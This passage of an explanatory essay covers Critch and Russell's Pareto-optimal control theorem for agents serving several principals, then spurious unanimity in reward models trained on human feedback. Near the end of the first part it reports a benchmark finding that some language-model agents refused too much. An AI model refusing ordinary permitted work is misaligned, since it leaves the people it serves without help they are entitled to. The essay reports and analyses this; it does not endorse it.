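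A single decision-maker can solve such a problem backwards, by finding the best final action for every possible history, then the best action before that, and so on. At each point, the agent should use its updated probabilities for the hidden coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on "Alice" is proportional to w₁ times the probability that Alice's model gave to the observations so far. This leads to the *Pareto-optimal control theorem*. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights such that, after every history h, it chooses an action a that maximises

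w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂ | h, a]

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities Alice and Bob gave to the observations, supposing the agent would act as it did. The expected utilities also depend on what the agent will do later, so the calculation has to start from the last step.

If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and don't affect the choice, so the agent uses fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, the principal who better predicted what the agent has seen gains weight relative to the other.

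Critch calls the proof easy. The agent still adds up people's expected utilities, as an observer with state-dependent utility can. The theorem adds an account of how such an agent must change its priorities as it learns.

### How the weights change

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 90 and 10 percent after rescaling.

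| Action after a red cake | Weighted value |
|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| Split | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 |
| All to Bob | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

The agent gives Alice the whole cake. But a change in weights doesn't always change the decision. If half a cake were worth 28 to each person, the agent would still split a red cake, and both people would have wanted to split it from the start because the bet is worth only 27.

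Part of the change is ordinary learning. An observer who averages people's probabilities can also give more weight to whoever has predicted well, as when parliament approved the road. But that observer would use the better forecasts to serve both people's interests, and would still split the cake. The Pareto-optimal agent also gives more weight to the better forecaster's *interests*, because the hidden coin always pairs each person's beliefs with that person's own tastes, whereas Levi's method combines one person's beliefs with the other's tastes.

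Critch calls the coin a fiction that creates a correlation between "is" and "ought". He suggests that updating on it might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question, because the agent seems to learn which utility function is correct. But a red cake is evidence that Alice is good at predicting the colour of cakes, not that she deserves more of them.

The effect can build up. Suppose there are three cakes, each person adds up their utility from all three, and both treat the colours as independent. After two red cakes, the weights are 81 to 1 in Alice's favour. If the third cake is green, Bob has predicted better this time, but the weights only fall to 9 to 1 in her favour, so Alice gets the green cake as well.

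In the interview, Critch describes this as settling a small bet at every step, so that a principal with very inaccurate beliefs loses more and more influence. The ratio of Ann's money to Bob's followed the same rule in their series of 30 bets.

### The case against the bet

The bet on the cake has the same fault as the duel. In Critch and Russell's example, the bet gives one person a utility of 30 and the other 0, while sharing the cake gives a total of 40. The bet is therefore worse in total whatever the colour, unless one person's utility counts at least twice as much as the other's.

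No shared belief could justify the bet either. If q is the probability of a red cake, Alice prefers the bet to sharing only if 30q is more than 20, which means q is above 2/3. Bob prefers it only if the probability of a green cake is above 2/3, which means q is below 1/3. No q satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the no-betting test. At an even chance, for example, each person expects 15 from the bet and 20 from sharing.

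Critch and Russell do not make this comparison, and they don't cite Mongin. Critch comes closest to the objection in the interview, where he says the theorem is not normative and adds, "I don't think that's how you should do things". His example is a podcast guest who agrees to an interview because he wrongly thinks the recording software protects his privacy, while the host knows it doesn't. Both find the agreement attractive, but it penalises the guest for his mistake.

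This objection is about fairness to whoever turns out to be wrong. Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity applies before anyone knows who is wrong, and it doesn't depend on one party having better information.

Filan replies that stock markets also reward people with accurate beliefs, and that people continue to use them. Critch answers that people have revolted against the stock market, as in Occupy Wall Street, and that resources can pile up with the institutions that predict best. Filan points out that investors who know little can protect themselves by buying the whole market through an index fund, but he accepts that this doesn't carry over to the other cases they discuss. The comparison is also weak because an investor can usually decide how much to risk, whereas a principal in a shared system may be betting influence over everything the system does.

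### Bargaining as a reason to accept the bet

The best reply to these objections is that equal sharing may not be realistic. A party's *BATNA*, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it expects to get if negotiations fail. Critch wants agreements to be Pareto-optimal because a plan that could be improved for one side without making the other worse off may needlessly fall short of someone's BATNA.

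*New paper* (2017), a summary from Critch's employer at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this to AI developers. The aim is to find policies that each party prefers to both a simple compromise and racing.

For example, suppose that if Alice and Bob don't agree on a shared robot, each will send their own to grab the whole cake. Racing lowers each person's utility by 2 units, and each is 85 percent sure of winning. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.85 × 30 − 2 = 23.5.

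| | Each person expects | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 23.5 | 26 |
| Share equally | 20 | 40 |
| Bet on the colour | 27 | 30 |

Both reject equal sharing because they think they can do better by racing, but they accept the bet. The bet raises the actual total by 4 compared with the race, whoever would have won and whatever the colour.

The bet even passes the no-betting test when the alternative is a race. If red and green are equally likely and each person has an even chance of winning the race, each expects 15 from the bet and 13 from the race. The bet can therefore be a genuine improvement on racing even though it is a spurious improvement on sharing. An observer who could impose equal sharing should do so, but a mediator who needs both parties' consent has a good reason to propose the bet.

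This argument depends on the parties' beliefs staying as they are. Alice and Bob can't both have an 85 percent chance of winning, so their BATNAs also depend on conflicting beliefs. If someone convinced them that their chances were even, each would expect 13 from racing and would accept equal sharing, which is worth 20. Critch and Russell recommend work on helping principals share information, which could lead to better agreements than a bet. Critch tells Filan he would like mechanisms that give everyone who governs a powerful AI system the same information.

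Alice and Bob have also made an agreement, which counts for more than a shared preference. But nations bargain on behalf of their citizens, most of whom have not agreed to anything, so their governments are in the same position as Nehring's trustees.

### Would the loser keep to the agreement?

An agreement that prevents a race is useful only if it lasts. Critch and Russell note that explicit bets could make contracts more attractive, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contracts after the bets are settled.

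The three cakes show when this willingness might end. Suppose the first is red, and Bob still thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to be green. Under the agreement, he gets half of the second cake if it is green, and all of the third if both are green, so he expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 30 = 42.3 from the two cakes. Sharing them equally would give him 40, so he has no wish to leave. If the second cake is red too, he will get none of the third under the agreement, whatever its colour, so he would then rather share it.

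Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated a losing principal's prospects using a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move will succeed. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20 percent chance of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent can always see which square it is on. Desai and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy for the combined decision problem and ran it both in a world where every move succeeds and in one where 20 percent of moves fail.

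In the world where every move succeeds, the agent first headed for goal 2. It turned towards goal 1 at the ninth frame, after eight successful moves. Principal 2 had given each success a probability of 0.8, so Principal 1's weight had grown by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, relative to Principal 2's.

In the world where moves can fail, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Multiplying zero by any probability still gives zero, so a principal who is certain of something can permanently lose all influence through a single surprise. If Principal 1 had instead thought that moves succeed 99 percent of the time, the failure would have cut their relative weight to 0.01/0.2, or one twentieth, and about 14 successful moves would then have restored it.

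Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would judge their own prospects at each point on the agent's route. From each point, they ran 100 simulations in which the world worked as that principal believed, and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's estimated chance of success was high until the agent turned at the ninth frame, then fell sharply. Principal 1's disappeared as soon as the first move failed.

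These results show when a principal might want to leave, as Desai and colleagues intended, but they can't show whether real people or governments would, because the simulated principals had no way to leave and never changed their beliefs. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one referee wanted more experiments, including some in which the agent can't see the whole state, since the theory covers such cases. Another doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, because in practice they often prefer a fairer one.

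The principals could try to solve the problem by making the agent impossible to change. Alice could then rely on the agreement, but Bob would have no way out if his beliefs turned out to be badly wrong. When Filan asks how the research might do harm, Critch describes a similar case in which people adopt the formula because it looks good to all of them, and those with false beliefs end up much worse off.

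### Choosing weights and reporting beliefs

The theorem leaves the starting weights to the principals. A policy of always giving Alice the cake is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. Less extreme weights can also leave a principal with less than their BATNA. If Alice's starting weight is between 9/11 and 18/19, she gets all of a red cake and half of a green one. Bob expects only 18, less than he would get from equal sharing.

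At exactly 9/11, the agent is indifferent between this policy and the bet. If Alice and Bob want a compromise between the two, with expected utilities of 28 and 22.5, the weights alone won't produce it. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the set's boundary curves and each pair of weights picks out a single point.

Principals may also have a reason to lie about their beliefs, even though the framework gives more weight to those who predict the observations well. One of the NeurIPS referees thought this weighting removes the problem, but the cake example shows that it doesn't. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob reports his beliefs honestly, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely.

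| | Alice's probability, as reported | Bob's probability | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cake | 0.5 | 0.1 | All to Alice |
| Green cake | 0.5 | 0.9 | Split |

The agent gives someone the whole cake only if their weight is more than twice the other person's. If Alice hides her confidence and the cake is green, Bob's weight is only 1.8 times hers, so she gets half the cake instead of none. She still gets the whole cake if she is right. By her real beliefs, her expected utility rises from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

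Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) examines a similar problem for robots that learn what several people want by watching them. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their inferred rewards, so people may misrepresent their preferences to get a better result. The paper includes an impossibility result for people who act strategically and want very different things.

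Another open problem is how principals should trade information. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she might give up some of her weight in return for learning it. It is unclear how much weight she should give up, because the information may also change how much she expects to gain from the agreement. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* studies a related negotiation between experts with different priors who must choose a treatment.

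The model also treats the principals as ideal Bayesians who change their beliefs only when they observe something. Critch considers this a major shortcoming, since people and computers also change their beliefs by thinking longer. Bob might realise after the first red cake that his reasons for expecting green ones were poor. The agent would still use his original beliefs to set his weight.

### Research since 2018

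Critch told Filan in 2020 that a few people in different research groups were interested in the theorem, but that there had not been much follow-up work. Later work on agents with several principals has mostly addressed other problems.

Russell seems more willing than Critch to let the accuracy of people's beliefs affect how much their preferences count. According to a reader's summary in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, his book *Human Compatible* proposes that AI systems add up everyone's preferences, but give less weight to people whose beliefs match reality less well. This discount is hard to defend as fair, because people with false beliefs can suffer as much as anyone else. The bargaining argument doesn't justify it either, since most of the world's population would not be negotiating over the system.

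*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how AI researchers use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI system should maximise a weighted sum of human utilities. Citing Critch and Russell, it notes that the theorem requires shared beliefs. Anyone who uses this argument for a system that serves the public therefore has to explain what happens when people disagree about the facts.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) introduces PrincipalBench, which measures whether a language-model agent stays loyal to one principal while dealing with other people who push back. Among 13 leading models, some were selective about what they refused and others refused too much. Special instructions and further training only produced a trade-off, in which models that leaked less also refused more. Alice and Bob's robot, however, has to serve two principals, so loyalty alone doesn't determine whether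 it should honour their bet.

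## Unanimity in human feedback for AI models

Alice and Bob could negotiate over their robot's policy. Companies that build chatbots more often pay people to compare answers, then train the model on their choices. These raters don't negotiate. In the basic version of the method, they don't give reasons for their choices, so the company can't tell whether raters who agree have the same reasons.

### From comparisons to rewards

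The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score that helps predict the raters' choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The usual way to fit the rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, it assumes that raters choose the first with probability

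1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If 75 percent of raters choose the first answer, and no other comparisons affect the fit, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is ln 3, or about 1.1. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that fitting rewards this way assumes a single true reward function, which everyone's choices reflect with some noise. When raters want different things, fitting one reward model combines their preferences in a way nobody has openly chosen.

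A choice between two answers also combines the rater's beliefs and values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* stresses that raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than report what they want for themselves. But a rater's judgment of whether medical advice is helpful still depends on what they believe the treatment does and which effects they count as benefits.

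### Two raters and a drug

Suppose a user asks whether his father, who has incurable cancer, should take a certain drug. One answer recommends the drug and the other recommends against it. The drug will either lengthen the father's life but worsen his symptoms, or shorten his life but ease them. Ann cares more about a longer life, and Bob cares more about comfort. Both assign a value of 0 to going without the drug.

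| | Longer life, worse symptoms | Shorter life, milder symptoms | Expected value of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 4 | −6 | 3 |
| Bob's value | −6 | 4 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **−2** | **−2** | |
| Ann's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Bob's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 | |

Both raters choose the answer that recommends the drug. But Ann would recommend it only if she thought it more than 60 percent likely to lengthen life, and Bob would recommend it only if he thought it less than 40 percent likely to do so. As in the duel, no shared probability could justify both choices.

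The reward model receives two votes for the drug, just as it would from raters who agreed that the drug both lengthens life and eases symptoms. If 100 raters resemble Ann or Bob, and 95 choose the drug while the other five click the wrong button, the fitted gap is ln 19, or about 2.9. Training then pushes the chatbot strongly towards recommending a drug whose total value is negative whatever its effects are.

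Applying Mongin's argument to raters is an inference. *Beyond Preferences* comes closest to it in stating that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs, but that point is about the theoretical case for adding up utilities, not raters' choices.

The case for respecting the agreement is also weaker here than in the duel, because neither rater is the patient. Nehring's right to make one's own mistakes doesn't cover advice for someone else's father, so Ann and Bob are more like the father's trustees. *Beyond Preferences* describes a good assistant as one that respects the user's values and helps him make an informed choice. On that view, the best answer would explain what is known about the drug's effects and ask what the father wants. Neither answer in the comparison does this.

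### How a reward model can overrule everyone

In the drug example, the reward model follows an agreement it shouldn't. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found the opposite problem, which is that standard methods can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

They study *linear* rewards, where each answer has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each rater also ranks answers by a weighted sum, using their own weights, which the engineers don't know. We can see the problem with four answers and two features, detail and warmth, both measured relative to answer C. Three quarters of the raters score answers by detail + 3 × warmth. The rest dislike detail and score answers by warmth − 3 × detail. Every rater compares every pair of answers.

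| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 500 | −500 | 1.40 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 400 | −200 | 0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted reward ranks D last. The Bradley–Terry fit weights detail at about 0.0055 and warmth at about 0.0029, so D loses more reward for being less detailed than it gains for being warmer.

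This happens because large differences affect the fit most. A and B differ only in detail, and most raters prefer A, so detail needs a substantial weight. The minority's opposition limits how large the rewards for A and B can become. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly, rather than as a tie, adds only about 0.001 to the error that the method minimises.

Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with every fitting method that minimises a convex penalty that never falls as the error grows, apart from trivial cases. Their own counterexample has six answers. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains one incorrect set of weights, which can be corrected. The failure occurs only if the model is restricted in the rewards it can give. According to Ge and colleagues, earlier work showed that the Bradley–Terry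 model respects unanimous preferences if it can give each answer any reward. But such a model couldn't evaluate new answers, which is what a reward model is for.

Ge and colleagues show that any rule that uses only the majority's choice in each comparison, and has to produce a linear reward, must sometimes violate a unanimous preference. When no linear reward can satisfy every majority, the rule has to violate some of them, and it treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority.

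Their solution adapts a voting rule named after Arthur Copeland, which scores each option by how many others it beats in majority votes. The new rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward could put there without violating a unanimous preference. In the example, A beats three answers, B beats two, D beats one and C beats none. The majority's own scores are a linear reward that produces this order, so the rule ranks D above C.

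Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. The counterexample shows that unanimity can fail, but not how often it does in practice or how much it matters when the two answers are almost the same.

### Richer reward models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that making the reward model more flexible isn't enough to avoid the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct examples in which everyone prefers one answer to another but the best-fitting reward ranks them the other way. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their weights. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if the architecture is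 fixed.

They then change the data instead of the model. Each comparison has a direction, which shows how the two answers' features differ, and a length, which shows how much they differ. Rescaling all the comparisons in the example to the same length makes the difference between C and D count as much as the difference between A and B. The fit then gives warmth far more weight than detail and ranks D above C.

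Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best-fitting linear reward respects every unanimous preference if all voters' weight vectors have the same length, the comparisons cover all directions evenly, and at least two voters' vectors point in different directions. Under these conditions, a voter's contribution to the error depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and the angle between it and the voter's own. Suppose the reward opposed a change that every voter wants. Turning its vector towards that change, without altering its length, would bring it closer in angle to every voter's vector. This would reduce every voter's contribution to the error, so the original reward can't have been the best fit.

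Real comparisons don't cover all directions evenly, and the guarantee can fail if their lengths vary with direction. Engineers can rescale the lengths easily, but they may have to reweight the data or collect more to balance the directions.

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the data and let the reward depart from a linear function of the features. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it cannot put the middle answer first. Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's reward. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with all unanimous preferences, and with as many majority preferences as possible when the majority preferences form a cycle. If the linear part gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's reward puts it first.

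The corrections exist only for answers that raters have already compared, so a company can use only the linear part for new answers. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part's mistakes. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices separately, this version's linear reward violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences in total than a linear Bradley–Terry model. The improvement is modest and does not show whether people would find the resulting chatbot's answers better.

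All of these methods use only people's rankings or comparisons, so they would preserve Ann and Bob's agreement about the drug just as firmly as the raters' agreement about C and D.

### When agreement deserves protection

The preference for D over C is a good candidate for protection. Everyone values warmth, and the majority cares about it enough to give up a little detail. Nobody's choice depends on a disputed fact, so a reward model that ranks C above D is wrong.

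With many raters, complete agreement is rare. If each rater independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring one answer, three raters will all prefer it 73 percent of the time, but 50 raters only 0.5 percent of the time. Partly for this reason, Hollender and Kraiczy apply the Pareto principle mainly to written principles. In *constitutional AI*, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model compares answers using a written list of principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If one answer is more helpful, honest and harmless than another, it should get a higher reward.

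Conitzer and colleagues also suggest treating principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as voters. They compare this to choosing between scientific theories by several virtues, such as simplicity. Principles have no beliefs, so this avoids the usual source of spurious unanimity, differences in belief. If one person thinks one answer is better than another on every criterion that matters, that person seems to have no reason to prefer the second.

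But the people who score the answers may still assume different facts. Suppose one answer recommends a herbal remedy and another recommends a mild painkiller. The people who score helpfulness prefer the first answer because they think the remedy is powerful, while the people who score harmlessness prefer it because they think the remedy does nothing.

| | More helpful answer | More harmless answer |
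|---|---|---|
| **If the remedy is powerful** | Remedy | Painkiller |
| **If the remedy does nothing** | Painkiller | Remedy |

The remedy wins on both criteria only because one verdict comes from the table's first row and the other from its second. Hollender and Kraiczy don't discuss such a case, but it follows from combining their approach with separate scorers. Having the same person or model score every criterion would help, provided the scorer assumes the same facts each time.

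People can also agree for opposite reasons without disagreeing about any facts. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* relates AI systems to a paradox Amartya Sen published in 1970. A prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let a second man read it. The second man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Both therefore prefer the prude reading it to the second man reading it. Yet if each decides only about his own reading, the second man reads the book and the prude doesn't. A chatbot's raters face similar questions when they judge what other users should see, and their agreement is then a poor reason to override those users' choices.

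Agreement between people who usually disagree may seem especially trustworthy. Community Notes, which adds context to social media posts, relies on this idea. It estimates how much of each rating is due to the rater sharing the note's political outlook and how much is due to the note's quality. Suppose a note has a quality of 0.5, and its slant raises one side's ratings by 0.4 and lowers the other's by 0.4. If three quarters of the raters belong to the first side, the average rating is 0.7, but the system still estimates the note's quality at 0.5.

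This is a sensible defence against a partisan majority, but it wouldn't detect spurious unanimity. If each side rates an ambiguous note highly because it thinks the note supports its own position, the system will attribute the high ratings to quality.

### Asking for more than a choice

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose openly how to combine raters' judgements. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to each question, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings into one before anyone fits a reward model. An explicit rule is easier to examine and criticise. But most familiar voting rules respect unanimity, so a jury of people like Ann and Bob would still recommend the drug.

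Another of their proposals is closer to Mongin's concern. Raters would justify their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to score answers on each principle separately, then learn how to combine the scores.

Suppose the list includes prolonging life and relieving symptoms, and raters score each from −1 to 1. Ann, who is 90 percent sure that the drug lengthens life, might give it 0.8 for prolonging life and −0.8 for relieving symptoms. Bob would give the reverse. The average score on each principle is then zero, so the drug's apparent advantage disappears. The proposal could work as a remedy for conflicting beliefs if the principles describe effects that people can check, though Conitzer and colleagues don't offer it as one. A principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" would hide the conflict again.

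Developers could also ask about beliefs and values directly. They could ask raters to suppose that trials have shown the drug to lengthen life and worsen symptoms, and then to suppose the opposite. Ann would recommend the drug only in the first case and Bob only in the second. Since they disagree in both cases, their original agreement must have come from their different beliefs. The developers could then take the facts from medical trials and ask raters only about values.

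This would also let developers treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. Conitzer and colleagues argue that consulting diverse people is fairer, gives more accurate answers to factual questions and makes people more likely to accept the system. Developers could give raters' values equal weight for fairness and still give better-informed raters more weight on factual questions to improve accuracy.

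Hypothetical questions take longer, and raters may find it hard to set aside what they believe, as Mongin feared. People's stated values may also differ from the ones that guide their choices. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, cite a study in which people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey.

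Rodemann and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on observed behaviour and more on explicit axioms, since people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Whether this helps with spurious unanimity depends largely on which axioms developers choose. The unrestricted Pareto principle is a simple and attractive axiom, but a developer who adopted it would have to accept Ann and Bob's verdict on the drug.

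Developers could also let raters talk before they choose, which the Stanford chapter suggests as a way to reduce noise in their judgements. In the drug example, this could change the result. If Ann and Bob compare their evidence and both conclude that the drug is equally likely to have either effect, each gives it a value of −1 and they both recommend against it. If they both settle on a 70 percent chance that it lengthens life, Ann still supports it with a value of 1, but Bob opposes it with a value of −3. No shared belief would lead them both to favour the drug. If they keep their original beliefs, however, they will still agree, and the developers will still need to ask for their reasons.

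*Beyond Preferences* would move the discussion from individual answers to general rules. It argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and developers should be able to justify them to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether a rule is acceptable would then depend on the reasons for it as well as its popularity, which fits Mongin's view better than simply counting preferences does.

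Even so, people can agree on rules for conflicting reasons. A drug's supporters and critics might both want chatbots to report the results of the next large trial because each side expects the results to prove it right. At least one side will be disappointed, but both can accept in advance another reason for the rule, that users should know what the trial found. The two sides share no comparable reason for chatbots to recommend the drug.
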